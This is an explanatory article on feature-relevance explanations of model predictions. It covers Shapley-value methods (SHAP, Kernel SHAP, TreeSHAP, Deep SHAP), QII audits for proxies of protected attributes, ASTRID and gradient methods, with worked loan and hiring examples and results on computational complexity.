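# Feature-relevance explanations of model predictions: SHAP, QII, ASTRID and the disagreements among methods

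## What a feature-relevance explanation is

A feature-relevance explanation gives each input of a trained model a score for how much it contributed to the model's output. People use these explanations for models that are too complex to understand by reading them, such as neural networks or forests of several hundred decision trees. In *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, a survey for people who build models in industry, Belle and Papantonis (2021) define the category by its result, a ranking of importance scores in which higher scores mark variables that were more important to the model.

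Lending is the usual example. A bank trains a model on past loans, and the model rejects a new applicant. Which entries on the application form mattered most? A creditor in the United States needs an answer of some kind, because the notice of denial, due within 30 days, must give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them (Consumer Compliance Outlook, *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*). Datta, Sen and Zick (2016) point out in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* that the answer can also expose a wrong entry in the applicant's file, and that an oversight agency could use it to check a system for discrimination.

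A feature is one input variable of the model, such as income or age (some papers call it an attribute or input). A feature's attribution is the score it receives. Attributions are usually signed, positive if the feature pushed the output up and negative if it pushed it down, and sorting them by size gives the ranking. A local explanation covers a single prediction, such as the refusal of one applicant, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over a whole dataset.

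Many of the methods need only black-box access to the model, a term Datta and colleagues take from software testing. It means that the tester can give the system any input and observe every output without needing to look inside.

The scores describe the model directly and the world only indirectly. A large attribution for income means that this model's output depended on income in this case, not that a higher income would make the applicant more likely to repay. Sarpong and Commey (2026) call confusing these two claims a major source of misreading in high-stakes settings in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, their survey of the mathematics behind these methods.

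### Taking features away

Removing a feature and seeing what changes shows what the feature contributes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found 26 published methods based on this idea, some from subfields whose papers rarely cite each other. The methods differ mainly in how their designers answered two questions.

One choice is what to substitute for a removed feature, since most models cannot run on an input with a missing value. The designer can use a fixed value, such as zero or the feature's average. A single reference input made of such values is called a baseline. The designer can instead draw replacement values from a sample of real cases, called the background data, and average the model's outputs over the draws. A third option is to train a new model without the feature, but this takes a lot of computation because every set of features needs its own model.

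The value function v(S) gives the model's output when only the features in a set S are available. For the empty set, v is the reference output, for an applicant about whom nothing is known. For the full set, it is the prediction the model actually made. Covert and colleagues treat what v measures as a separate choice, and list methods in which it measures the model's error instead, either on one case or over a whole dataset, which makes the explanation global. Much of the later argument about these methods is over which values should stand in for the missing features. A conditional value function uses values that are likely given the known features, while an interventional one takes them from the background data regardless of the known features.

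The other question is how to reduce the values of v to the one score per feature that the applicant wants. With d features there are 2<sup>d</sup> sets, more than a million for twenty features. The basic unit is the marginal contribution, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), which is the change in v when feature i joins a set S that did not contain it. A feature has one marginal contribution for each set it can join, and these can differ a great deal. A quick method uses only one of them, for example the drop when the feature is removed from the full set or the rise when it is added to the empty set.

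### The Shapley value

The Shapley value uses all of them. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a rule for dividing the earnings of a group among its members, and Datta and colleagues explain it with a picture of players who walk into a room one at a time, in random order. Each player collects the amount by which the group's earnings rise when she enters. Her Shapley value is what she collects on average over all possible orders. For a model, the players are features and the earnings are v:

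$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here N is the set of all d features, |S| is the number of features in S, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves i out. The bracketed term is the marginal contribution. The fraction in front is the probability that, in a random order of the features, exactly the members of S come before i. With three features, the weight is 1/3 for the empty set (i comes first), 1/6 for each set containing one other feature (i comes second), and 1/3 for the set containing both (i comes last). Other weightings exist; for example, the Banzhaf value, which also comes from the study of voting power, gives all four sets a weight of 1/4.

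People usually prefer Shapley's weights because they guarantee certain properties. The attributions sum to the prediction minus the reference output, a property called completeness (efficiency in game theory, and local accuracy in some machine-learning papers). Two features that make the same difference to every set receive the same score, and a feature that never makes any difference receives zero. Shapley proved that no other rule has these properties and is also additive, meaning that the scores for the sum of two value functions are the sums of the scores for each. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, extended a uniqueness result of this kind to explanations of models. But as Sarpong and Commey stress, the result takes the value function v as given, so two people who choose different value functions can both compute correct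 Shapley values for the same prediction and get different numbers.

Computing the sum exactly requires evaluating v on all 2<sup>d</sup> sets, which Sarpong and Commey say is generally infeasible beyond about twenty features. In practice, people often average over a few thousand random orders instead.

### A worked example

Datta and colleagues use a model with two features, age and income, that approves an applicant only if the applicant is old and has a high income. Suppose that 20% of people are old, that 50% have a high income, and that the two are independent. Because of this independence, the conditional and interventional value functions agree.

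The model approves an old applicant with a high income, so its output is 1. If we knew neither her age nor her income, we would expect approval with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If we knew only that she is old, the probability would be 0.5, the chance that her income is high. If we knew only that her income is high, it would be 0.2, the chance that she is old. If we knew both, it would be 1.

There are two orders. If age comes first, it lifts v from 0.1 to 0.5, a contribution of 0.4, and income then lifts it from 0.5 to 1, a contribution of 0.5. If income comes first, it lifts v from 0.1 to 0.2, a contribution of 0.1, and age then adds 0.8. Averaging over the two orders:

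- age: (0.4 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.6
- income: (0.1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.3

The scores sum to 0.9, which is the prediction of 1 minus the reference output of 0.1, as completeness requires.

Age gets twice as high a score as income, even though the rule treats them alike, because being old is rarer in the population than having a high income. Learning that an applicant is old therefore moves the expected output further. If the two percentages were swapped, the scores would swap too, with no change to the model.

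The quick methods give different scores for the same applicant. Removing each feature from the full set gives age 0.8 and income 0.5, a total of 1.3. Adding each feature to the empty set gives age 0.4 and income 0.1, a total of 0.5. All three methods rank age first, so for her the choice of method would change the scores but not the ranking.

The same arithmetic covers everyone else, including the people the model refuses:

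| Applicant | Output | v, nothing known | v, age known | v, income known | Age's attribution | Income's attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, high income | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Old, low income | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Young, high income | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.15 | 0.05 |
| Young, low income | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The explanation is clear for the refused applicant in the second row, whose income counted against her and whose age counted in her favour. The last row is harder to accept, because this applicant fails both tests, yet each feature gets only 0.05 of blame, less than the one failed test gets in either of the two rows above (0.3 for income, 0.15 for age). This follows from completeness. The model refuses 90% of people, so a refusal lies only 0.1 below the reference output, and since neither feature counts in this applicant's favour,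 their blame must total 0.1. The Shapley value still does better here than removing one feature at a time, which gives both features zero because changing either entry alone would leave the refusal in place. Datta and colleagues call it misleading to conclude from this that neither feature has any influence, since changing both would reverse the decision.

The table also shows that local and global rankings can differ. The average size of the attributions over the whole population is 0.16 for age and 0.10 for income. Age therefore ranks higher globally, but income ranks higher for the old applicant with a low income.

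### Methods that work differently

Several other methods come up repeatedly in comparisons with the Shapley-based ones.

LIME makes many altered copies of the input, with some features switched off or replaced, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The coefficients of this linear model are the scores.

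The next methods use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one feature changes slightly, so they suit models with smooth outputs, such as neural networks. Gradient times input multiplies each feature's gradient by the feature's value. It needs about the least computation of any attribution method, but its scores satisfy completeness only if the model is linear.

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting gradients, or their absolute values. This removes much of the speckle from explanations of image classifiers, but the user has to choose how much noise to add.

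Integrated Gradients averages each feature's gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the actual input. It then multiplies that average by the difference between the feature's input value and its baseline value. The resulting scores always satisfy completeness, which means they sum to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline.

Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among the people in the dataset and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. It is a global method and treats features one at a time.

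Two of the gradient methods, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, disagree even on a very simple function. Sarpong and Commey take a model that multiplies its two inputs and consider the point where both are 1. The output and both gradients are also 1 there. Gradient times input therefore gives each feature 1, for a total of twice the output. Integrated Gradients, starting from a baseline of zeros, gives each feature one half, and so does the Shapley value with the same baseline. None of the gradient methods can explain the loan rule above, because its output jumps from refusal to approval and has no slope to measure.

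### What surveys put in the category

Belle and Papantonis classify SHAP, QII (the Quantitative Input Influence of Datta, Sen and Zick) and ASTRID, which Henelius and colleagues published in 2017, as feature-relevance methods. They classify LIME as a simplification method because it replaces the model with a simpler one near the case being explained. Lundberg and Lee put LIME in the same class as SHAP because both produce a sum of one score per feature. Both descriptions of LIME are accurate, so which methods count as feature relevance depends on whether one classifies them by how they work or by what they return.

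ASTRID fits awkwardly on either view because it sorts features into groups that a classifier uses together, whereas SHAP and QII give each feature a score. The groups do not rank the features. Belle and Papantonis describe ASTRID as searching for a subset of features on which a retrained model would perform as well as the original, which leaves out the grouping. They also list as a weakness of feature-relevance explanations that the scores carry no information about how features interact. This is a fair criticism of a list of scores, because age could score 0.6 and income 0.3 whether the model combines the two features or simply adds points for each. The criticism does not apply to ASTRID, whose output shows which features act jointly.

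## SHAP: dividing a prediction among its features

Others had applied Shapley's 1953 formula to statistical models before Lundberg and Lee. In 2001, Stan Lipovetsky and Michael Conklin introduced Shapley regression values, which measure how important each variable is in a linear regression whose variables are strongly correlated. Their method trains a separate regression on every set of features. Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko's Shapley sampling values avoid this retraining by keeping one trained model and replacing absent features with values from the training data. Their method then averages the marginal contributions over a random sample of feature orders. QII, from 2016, includes a nearly identical estimator.

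Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in 2017. They argued that several methods not based on game theory, including LIME, produce explanations of the same mathematical form, and that within this form only the Shapley value has the properties they require of an explanation.

### The additive form

Lundberg and Lee treat an explanation as a model in its own right, one that is simple enough to read and that approximates the original model around a single prediction. In an additive feature attribution method, the explanation model is a sum:

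$$g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i z_i$$

Each z<sub>i</sub> is 1 if feature i is known and 0 if it is absent. The φ<sub>i</sub> are the attributions, and φ<sub>0</sub> is the output when every feature is absent. A method also needs a rule for turning a row of ones and zeros into an input for the original model, and this rule determines the value function. For images, LIME keeps a patch of pixels if its z<sub>i</sub> is 1 and replaces it with an average of the neighbouring pixels if its z<sub>i</sub> is 0.

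Six existing methods fit the form. Shapley regression values, Shapley sampling values and QII fit it by construction, and LIME's linear model is already a sum of this kind. The other two are for neural networks. DeepLIFT compares the network's output on the actual input with its output on a reference input, and passes the difference back through the layers to the features. Layer-wise relevance propagation amounts to DeepLIFT with every neuron's reference activation set to zero.

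### Three properties and one solution

Lundberg and Lee want the attributions to have three properties. Local accuracy is their name for completeness. Missingness means that a feature absent from the original input gets a score of zero, and all six methods satisfy this. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature's marginal contribution to every set stays the same or grows, the feature's attribution must not shrink.

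Some methods violate consistency, obvious as it may seem. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) demonstrates this with two small decision trees that score a patient's risk of disease. Tree A gives 80 to patients with both a fever and a cough, and 0 to everyone else. Tree B does the same but adds 10 if the patient has a cough. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common, and the prediction being explained is for a patient with both symptoms.

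The Saabas method, an earlier way to explain trees, follows the patient's path from the root and credits each feature with the change in average output at its split. Tree A splits on fever first, and the average rises from 20 to 40 at the fever split and from 40 to 80 at the cough split, so cough gets 40. Tree B depends more on cough and splits on it first. The average rises from 25 to 50 at the cough split and then to 90 at the fever split, so cough gets only 25, even though it matters more in tree B than in tree A.

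The Shapley value averages over both orders, so the layout of the tree has no such effect here. Cough gets 30 in tree A. In tree B it adds 25 if it comes first and 45 if it comes second, for an average of 35. Gain, a widely used global measure, sums the reduction in error over all of a feature's splits. The same paper shows that it fails in the same way as the Saabas method.

Lundberg and Lee build on a 1985 result by the economist H. Peyton Young to prove that only Shapley values have all three properties, so any other additive method must break local accuracy or consistency somewhere. LIME breaks local accuracy even on the loan rule. If it halves a set's weight for each absent feature, the best fit for the old applicant with a high income gives age 0.67 and income 0.37, a total of 1.03, although the output rose by only 0.9.

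This is a strong argument for the Shapley value over other ways of combining the values of v, but the three properties do not determine which v to use. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional value function. To make the computation feasible, they often assume that the features are independent, which in practice means using the interventional value function.

### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values for any model from its inputs and outputs alone. It works in four steps:

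1. Draw a sample of feature sets.
2. For each set S, estimate v(S) by filling in the absent features from the background data and averaging the model's outputs.
3. Give each set a weight that depends only on its size, using the Shapley kernel:

$$\pi(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

4. Fit the additive model g to the values of v by weighted least squares. The coefficients are the attributions.

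The formula gives infinite weight to the empty set and the full set, because its denominator is zero for both. Kernel SHAP therefore turns them into constraints. As Sarpong and Commey write them, φ<sub>0</sub> must equal v(∅), and all the coefficients must sum to the model's prediction (completeness).

With ten features, a set of one or nine has a weight of 0.1, and a set of five only about 0.0014. Very small and very large sets count most because they show most directly what one feature does by itself or what changes when it alone is missing. LIME's weights decline steadily as more features go missing. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2016), a short precursor to the SHAP paper, compared the two kernels on a decision tree with ten features and found that LIME's kernel reversed the sign of some effects.

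The loan applicant example shows how a regression can reproduce an average over orders. With two features, the sets {age} and {income} have equal weight. Since φ<sub>0</sub> must be 0.1 and the two attributions must sum to 0.9, only age's attribution is left to fit. An attribution of 0.4 for age (0.5 minus 0.1) would match the set {age} exactly. An attribution of 0.1 for income would match the set {income} exactly, leaving 0.8 for age. These two values, 0.4 and 0.8, are age's marginal contributions in the two orders. Least squares gives age their average, 0.6, which leaves 0.3 for income.

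The match holds for any number of features if the regression uses all 2<sup>d</sup> sets. Abraham Charnes and colleagues published an equivalent result in 1988, which Lundberg and Lee came across while preparing their paper. If the regression uses only a sample of the sets, it gives an estimate. In Lundberg and Lee's tests on decision trees, it needed fewer model runs than Shapley sampling values to reach the same accuracy, because every run helps to estimate every feature's score.

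Even with a sample of 2,000 sets and 100 background cases for each, explaining one applicant takes 200,000 runs of the model. Much faster methods exist for some kinds of model.

### Linear models

For a linear model the answer is a one-line formula. Take f(x) = b + Σ w<sub>j</sub>x<sub>j</sub> and use the interventional value function. A known feature contributes w<sub>j</sub>x<sub>j</sub> to v(S), and an absent one contributes its average, w<sub>j</sub>E[x<sub>j</sub>]. When feature j joins a set, the first term replaces the second and nothing else changes. Its marginal contribution is therefore the same for every set, and so is the average:

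$$\phi_j=w_j\,(x_j-E[x_j])$$

Suppose a credit score is 300 plus 4 points per thousand dollars of income minus 10 points per late payment. The average applicant earns $50,000 and has two late payments, so the average score is 480. An applicant with an income of $40,000 and five late payments scores 410. Her income's attribution is 4 × (40 − 50) = −40, and her late payments' is −10 × (5 − 2) = −30. The attributions sum to −70, the difference between her score and the average. Income has the larger effect on her score even though late payments have the larger coefficient.

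In this example φ<sub>0</sub> has to be 480, the average output. Lundberg and Lee state the result with φ<sub>0</sub> = b, which is 300 here. That satisfies local accuracy only if the weighted averages of the features add up to zero, as they do when the features have been centred on zero.

### Trees

Models made of many decision trees are very common for tabular data such as loan files and medical records. TreeSHAP, the algorithm in the 2018 paper, uses the structure of the trees to avoid going through the sets of features one by one.

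TreeSHAP computes v(S) by walking down each tree. At a split on a known feature, it follows the branch that matches the input. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way. Doing this separately for every set of features would take time proportional to TL2<sup>d</sup>, for d features and T trees with at most L leaves each. TreeSHAP instead makes one pass through each tree and tracks what proportion of the sets of each size would reach each node, because Shapley's weights depend on set size. This reduces the time to the order of TLD<sup>2</sup>, where D is the depth of the deepest tree. For a model with 100 features and trees of depth 10, a factor of 2<sup>100</sup> becomes a factor of 100. Lundberg and colleagues explained one prediction of such a model, with 1,000 trees, in 0.08 seconds.

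The speed also made it practical to compute SHAP interaction values, which separate the joint effect of two features from what each does alone. For the loan applicant, the joint effect is v with both features known, minus v with each known alone, plus v with neither: 1 − 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4. Each feature receives half of it, so age's 0.6 splits into 0.4 from age alone and 0.2 from the interaction, and income's 0.3 into 0.1 and 0.2. If the model had added separate points for age and income, the interaction would have been zero. These values partly answer the complaint that feature-relevance scores give no information about interactions, but they replace a list of d scores with a d × d table. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, estimated that for their dataset of 3,939 kidney patients, methods that do not exploit the tree structure would have needed almost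 two days of processor time for ordinary attributions and more than three years for interactions.

However, the standard version of TreeSHAP is flawed because it can give different explanations for two trees that make identical predictions. This happens because the share of training cases at a split depends on which splits came before it. Suppose that in the tree A example, fever and cough are correlated: half of all patients have each symptom, and 80% of those with one have the other. The average output is now 32. If the tree splits on fever first, TreeSHAP gives fever 36 and cough 12. If it splits on cough first, the scores swap. The two symptoms have the same effect on the output, and both the conditional and the interventional value function give 24 to each.

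Background SHAP, the alternative, fills in absent features from a sample of cases, so it depends only on the predictions, but it takes more computation. According to *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026), the standard version, usually called path-dependent, remains the most widely used because it is fast. An analyst who wants to compare features across trees with correlated inputs has good reason to use the background version despite the extra computation.

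### Neural networks

Deep SHAP adapts DeepLIFT. A neural network is a chain of simple operations, and for many of them the Shapley values are easy to compute exactly. For each operation, Deep SHAP divides an input's Shapley value by the difference between the input and its average, which gives a kind of slope called a multiplier. It then multiplies these slopes backwards through the network, much as one computes a gradient, so it does not need Kernel SHAP's repeated sampling. The result is approximate because combining the slopes this way treats the network as linear and assumes the features are independent.

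The error appears even in a network with one neuron. Suppose the neuron computes 2x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> − 1 and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The output is 2 at the input (1, 1) and 0 at a baseline of (0, 0). The sum inside the neuron rises from −1 to 2 while the output rises by 2, so the multiplier is 2/3. Deep SHAP gives x<sub>1</sub> a score of 1.33 and x<sub>2</sub> a score of 0.67. The exact Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5, because raising x<sub>1</sub> alone makes the output positive, while raising x<sub>2</sub> alone does not. Both pairs sum to 2, so completeness does not show that an approximation is close.

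### When exact computation is possible

Almost certainly, no algorithm can compute exact SHAP values efficiently for every kind of model. In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved that if the features are independent, computing SHAP values is as hard as computing the model's average output, up to a polynomial factor. One direction of the proof follows from completeness, because subtracting the sum of the attributions from the prediction gives the average. For the other direction, they showed how to recover the attributions from a modest number of averages, each computed with slightly shifted feature probabilities.

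The average output of a tree is easy to compute, because one can add up each leaf's value times the probability of reaching it. The average is also easy to compute for linear regression and sums of trees, but not for logistic regression, even though it is one of the simplest models in use. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that computing its average predicted probability is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the ways to make a logical formula true, for which nobody knows a fast method. Networks of sigmoid neurons include logistic regression as a special case, so computing their average output is #P-hard too. For logistic regression, one can avoid the problem by explaining the log-odds instead of the probability, because the log-odds are a linear function and the formula for linear models applies.

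When features depend on one another, SHAP values based on the conditional value function become hard to compute, even for a model that just returns one of its inputs. Computing them is also #P-hard when the distribution is the rows of a dataset, although averaging over those rows takes a single pass. The early papers presented TreeSHAP as an exact method for conditional expectations, but Van den Broeck and colleagues conclude that, barring a breakthrough in complexity theory, no change to the algorithm can make it exact in polynomial time.

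The other value functions are easier to compute for some models. In *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) proved that baseline and interventional values take only polynomial time for decision trees, linear regression and tree ensembles that predict a number, even with dependent features. The computation remains hard for tree ensembles that classify by majority vote and for neural networks, even with a single baseline. These worst-case results do not rule out good estimates for a particular network, but Marzouk and colleagues note that approximations such as Kernel SHAP have no formal guarantees.

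### From single cases to a global ranking

Analysts usually rank features for a model as a whole by computing SHAP values for every case in a dataset and averaging each feature's absolute values. They drop the signs because positive and negative scores cancel. In the loan example, the signed attributions of age and income each average exactly zero over the population.

Averaging a feature's absolute SHAP values hides the direction of its effect and combines the size of the effect with the number of people it affects. A feature that moves every prediction by 0.1 gets the same global score as one that moves 1% of predictions by 10 and leaves the rest unchanged. The second feature may worry a doctor or a loan officer more.

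Lundberg and colleagues found such features in a model of mortality trained on 14,407 people from a United States health survey. Many medical measurements ranked low on average but strongly affected the predicted risk for the few people with extreme values, almost always by raising it. To keep these rare effects visible, the researchers use a summary plot with one dot per person for each feature. A second kind of plot, of a feature's value against its attribution, showed that a blood pressure of 180 raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones, a difference that averaging would also hide.

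Computing attributions for every case can also help find faults after a model goes into use. The same researchers tested this on a model that predicted the length of hospital procedures from 2,185 features. They let v measure the model's error instead of its output, and deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 partway through the data. The overall error did not visibly change, but the attribution for room 6 shifted as soon as the swap began. The method also revealed a real, previously unnoticed fault, a temporary misconfiguration of the hospital's record system. This is some of the best evidence for SHAP's practical value, because the engineers could check what the scores pointed to.

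### Faster estimators since 2025

For models without a fast exact method, recent work has tried to get more accuracy out of each model run. One old trick is to evaluate every sampled set together with its complement, the set of all the other features. Practitioners knew that this helped but not quite why. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains the reason. In the loan example, age's score of 0.6 is half of (1 − 0.1) + (0.5 − 0.2), where the first difference is the full set minus the empty set and the second is age alone minus income alone. Every Shapley value is a weighted sum of such differences between a set and its complement. Whatever the two have in common cancels out, so an estimator doesn't need to learn it.

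Their method, OddSHAP, fits only the part of v that affects the Shapley values. It first trains a set of small trees on the sampled values to find the large interactions, then runs a regression that includes them. The researchers compared eleven estimators on eight tasks, with about 100 model runs per feature. On health survey data with 79 features, OddSHAP's mean squared error was about a sixtieth of that from sampling random orders, and about an eleventh of that from LeverageSHAP, an improved version of Kernel SHAP. OddSHAP was the most accurate on all four tasks with sixty features or more, but another method did better on each of the four smaller tasks.

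Another approach chooses the sets adaptively, making each new run where the scores are most uncertain. Until recently, choosing the sets took so long that this was worthwhile only for very slow models. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) cut this overhead by a factor of up to 1,634. In its tests, adaptive choice beat the best fixed schemes at equal total time when each run took at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand runs were enough. For faster models, it may still be better to use the time for extra runs.

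Tree explainers have become faster as well. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) describes PLTreeSHAP, an earlier improvement to Background SHAP. Its computation grows with the number of cases to explain plus the size of the background sample, instead of their product. For 10,000 customers and 1,000 background cases, the sum is 11,000 and the product is ten million. XGBoost, a popular library for tree models, now has a version of Quadrature-TreeSHAP for graphics processors. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports that a competing algorithm was faster than this version in 17 of 18 comparisons.

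FastSHAP trains a second network once, in advance, to output the attributions directly. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) notes that a new case then needs no separate optimisation and gets its scores in real time. However, the scores are only as good as the second network.

### Uses on language models

With a large language model, the features are usually pieces of text. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) used Kernel SHAP to measure how 100 adjectives in a prompt affected the output of several models. An exact calculation would have needed 2<sup>100</sup> evaluations. *Shapley in Context* (2026) applies Shapley values with a fixed baseline to predictions that language models make from financial text, and lists the amount of computation required as a notable limitation.

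*TokenShapley* (2025) addresses the narrower question of which part of a supplied document each word of an answer came from. It looks up similar passages by nearest-neighbour search, where exact Shapley values take little computation, so it needs no random sampling. The paper reports attribution accuracy 11 to 23% higher on two benchmarks.

Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, but the Shapley guarantees assume that v(S) is one fixed number. If each evaluation is partly random, two phrases with the same effect can receive different scores, and a phrase with no effect can receive a score above zero. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows which guarantees hold in which implementations, and finds that users have to trade speed against both the guarantees and agreement with the exact Shapley values.

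## QII: measuring influence by replacing inputs at random

Datta and colleagues introduced QII in 2016, a year before SHAP. They designed it for a different user, an auditor who has black-box access to a decision-making system and wants to know which inputs it uses. She cannot learn this from past decisions alone, because an input that the system ignores may still be correlated with its decisions.

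The example in the QII paper is a moving company that screens job applicants with a computer system, whose inputs include gender and the ability to lift heavy weights. Men in the applicant pool can lift more on average, so both inputs are correlated with being hired. Which one the system uses matters under United States discrimination law, because a company that selects for lifting ability may be able to plead business necessity.

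The auditor can find out by experiment. She replaces the gender entry in every woman's file with a random value, runs the system again, and sees whether it hires a different share of women. Then she restores gender and does the same with lifting ability. Suppose the system hires exactly those who can lift, 20% of the women and 60% of the men can, and equal numbers of women and men apply. Randomising gender changes nothing, so gender has no influence on this system, even though men are three times as likely to be hired. Randomising lifting ability raises the women's hiring rate from 20% to 40%, the rate for the whole pool, and doing the same for the men lowers their rate to 40% as well.

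### Quantities of interest

The auditor first has to decide what she wants to explain. Datta and colleagues call this the quantity of interest, Q. The influence of input i is the change in Q when random values replace the real ones:

$$\iota(i)=Q(X)-Q(X_{-i}U_i)$$

Here X stands for the real files, and X<sub>−i</sub>U<sub>i</sub> for the same files with each person's value of i replaced by the value from someone drawn at random from the dataset. The result is called unary QII because the formula changes one input at a time.

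Q can be the outcome for one person, the rate for a group, or the disparity between a group and everyone else. United States employment practice often measures disparity as a ratio, with a rule of thumb that the protected group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the other group's. Datta and colleagues use the absolute difference between the rates instead, because a ratio becomes unstable when few people in either group succeed. In the moving company, lifting ability has a different influence on each quantity:

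| Quantity of interest | With real files | With lifting ability randomised | Influence of lifting ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that one woman who can lift is hired | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Share of women hired | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Gap between men's and women's rates | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

Gender's influence is zero in every row. The last row shows that lifting ability is a proxy for gender, meaning an input that is correlated with a protected attribute and produces a gap between the groups. Many inputs may be correlated with gender, but only those that the system uses can cause the gap. QII does not determine whether using a proxy is acceptable. Datta and colleagues give the example of university admission tests, which most people accept even though the scores may be a proxy for several protected attributes.

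QII can also measure whether a person keeps the decision she received. The influence of an input is the probability that randomising it would change her decision, and averaging this probability over everyone gives a global score. For the loan rule that approves only old applicants with a high income, these averages happen to equal the average sizes of the Shapley attributions, 0.16 for age and 0.10 for income.

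### Replacing several inputs

Unary QII often assigns every feature an influence of zero. It does so for the young applicant with a low income, who fails both parts of the loan rule. Datta and colleagues trained a model to predict income from census data, and every feature had zero influence for more than half of the 19,537 people they checked.

They therefore define set QII, which randomises a whole set S of inputs together:

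$$\iota(S)=Q(X)-Q(X_{-S}U_S)$$

All the replacement values for one file come from the same randomly chosen person, so they are at least consistent with one another. If we randomise both the young applicant's age and income, she has a 10% chance of approval, so their joint influence is 0 − 0.1 = −0.1.

Marginal QII measures what input i adds once the inputs in S are already random:

$$\iota(i,S)=Q(X_{-S}U_S)-Q(X_{-(S\cup\{i\})}U_{S\cup\{i\}})$$

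For the same applicant, randomising age first contributes 0 and randomising income afterwards contributes −0.1. In the opposite order, income contributes 0 and age contributes −0.1. The Shapley value averages each input's contributions over both orders, giving −0.05 for each input.

If Q is whether an applicant keeps the decision she received, the Shapley scores always sum to the share of people who receive a different one. Datta and colleagues regard this as natural, since random changes seldom reverse a decision that nearly everyone gets. However, a refused applicant's scores therefore sum to a smaller total when the lender refuses most people, and she may find that harder to accept as an explanation.

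### Why the Shapley value

There are other ways to average marginal influences, so the choice of the Shapley value needs a justification. Shapley's proof that his formula is unique relies on the additivity axiom. Datta and colleagues write that this axiom makes little intuitive sense for influence, because it would require every influence to scale by the same constant as Q.

That objection is weak. Stating approval rates as percentages instead of fractions multiplies Q by 100, so the influences should also be multiplied by 100. Unary QII scales in the same way.

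An earlier paper from the same group, *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory* (2015), has a better argument. Datta, Datta and colleagues wanted a single score for each feature over a whole dataset, and required that relabelling a feature's values not change its score. If a feature has two values, A and B, it must therefore have the same influence, c, on a classifier that accepts only A as on one that accepts only B. Adding the two classifiers gives one that accepts everyone, so the feature no longer matters and its influence must be zero. Additivity makes that influence 2c, so c must also be zero. The paper extends this reasoning to show that any additive measure with these properties gives every feature a score of zero.

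The proof does not rule out additivity for QII's explanations of individuals, because those scores can be negative. If both values are equally common, the feature's influence for a person with value A is 0.5 on the first classifier and −0.5 on the second, which add up to zero.

Datta, Sen and Zick relied on Young's 1985 theorem, as Lundberg and Lee did a year later. The theorem replaces additivity with monotonicity, which Lundberg and Lee call consistency. If someone receives reports on two loan applications, and gender had a consistently larger effect in one of them, monotonicity requires the report on that application to give gender the higher score. Young proved that only the Shapley value combines this property with symmetry and completeness. Monotonicity is a more persuasive starting point than additivity, but it leads to the same scores, which are still additive.

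The main alternative to the Shapley value in the QII paper is the Banzhaf value, which gives equal weight to every set that a feature could join. The two values agree when there are only two features. With many features, nearly all sets contain about half of them, so the Banzhaf value mostly measures a feature's influence when about half the inputs are random. The Shapley value instead gives equal total weight to each set size.

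The Shapley and Banzhaf values can differ greatly. If an applicant fails ten tests and needs to pass all of them, the decision can change only if all ten inputs are randomised. The Shapley value gives each input a tenth of the joint influence, while the Banzhaf value gives each 1/512 of it, so the ten Banzhaf values add up to only about 2%.

The Banzhaf value lacks completeness, but if the analyst treats two features as one, the merged feature's score is the sum of the two original scores. This could be useful when a dataset records the same fact in two columns. Datta and colleagues suggest the Banzhaf value when large sets of features are likely to matter, and the Shapley value when small sets might matter too. They also point out that neither value reflects which changes are possible or desirable, so an analyst may have reason to use other weights.

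### Tests on census and arrest data

Datta and colleagues tried QII on two models, each built from a public dataset. The adult dataset comes from the United States census and records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The arrests dataset comes from a survey of Americans born between 1980 and 1984, and the researchers used it to predict whether a person had a history of arrests. The models stand in for systems that a lender or a police force might use, but neither was used in practice.

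They first trained each kind of model twice, once with gender as an input and once without it. For logistic regression on the adult data, removing gender reduced its QII from 0.036 to 0. The mutual information between gender and the model's decisions, a measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, fell only from 0.045 to 0.043, and their correlation fell only from 0.218 to 0.215. On the arrests data, QII fell from 0.135 to 0, while mutual information rose slightly from 0.049 to 0.050.

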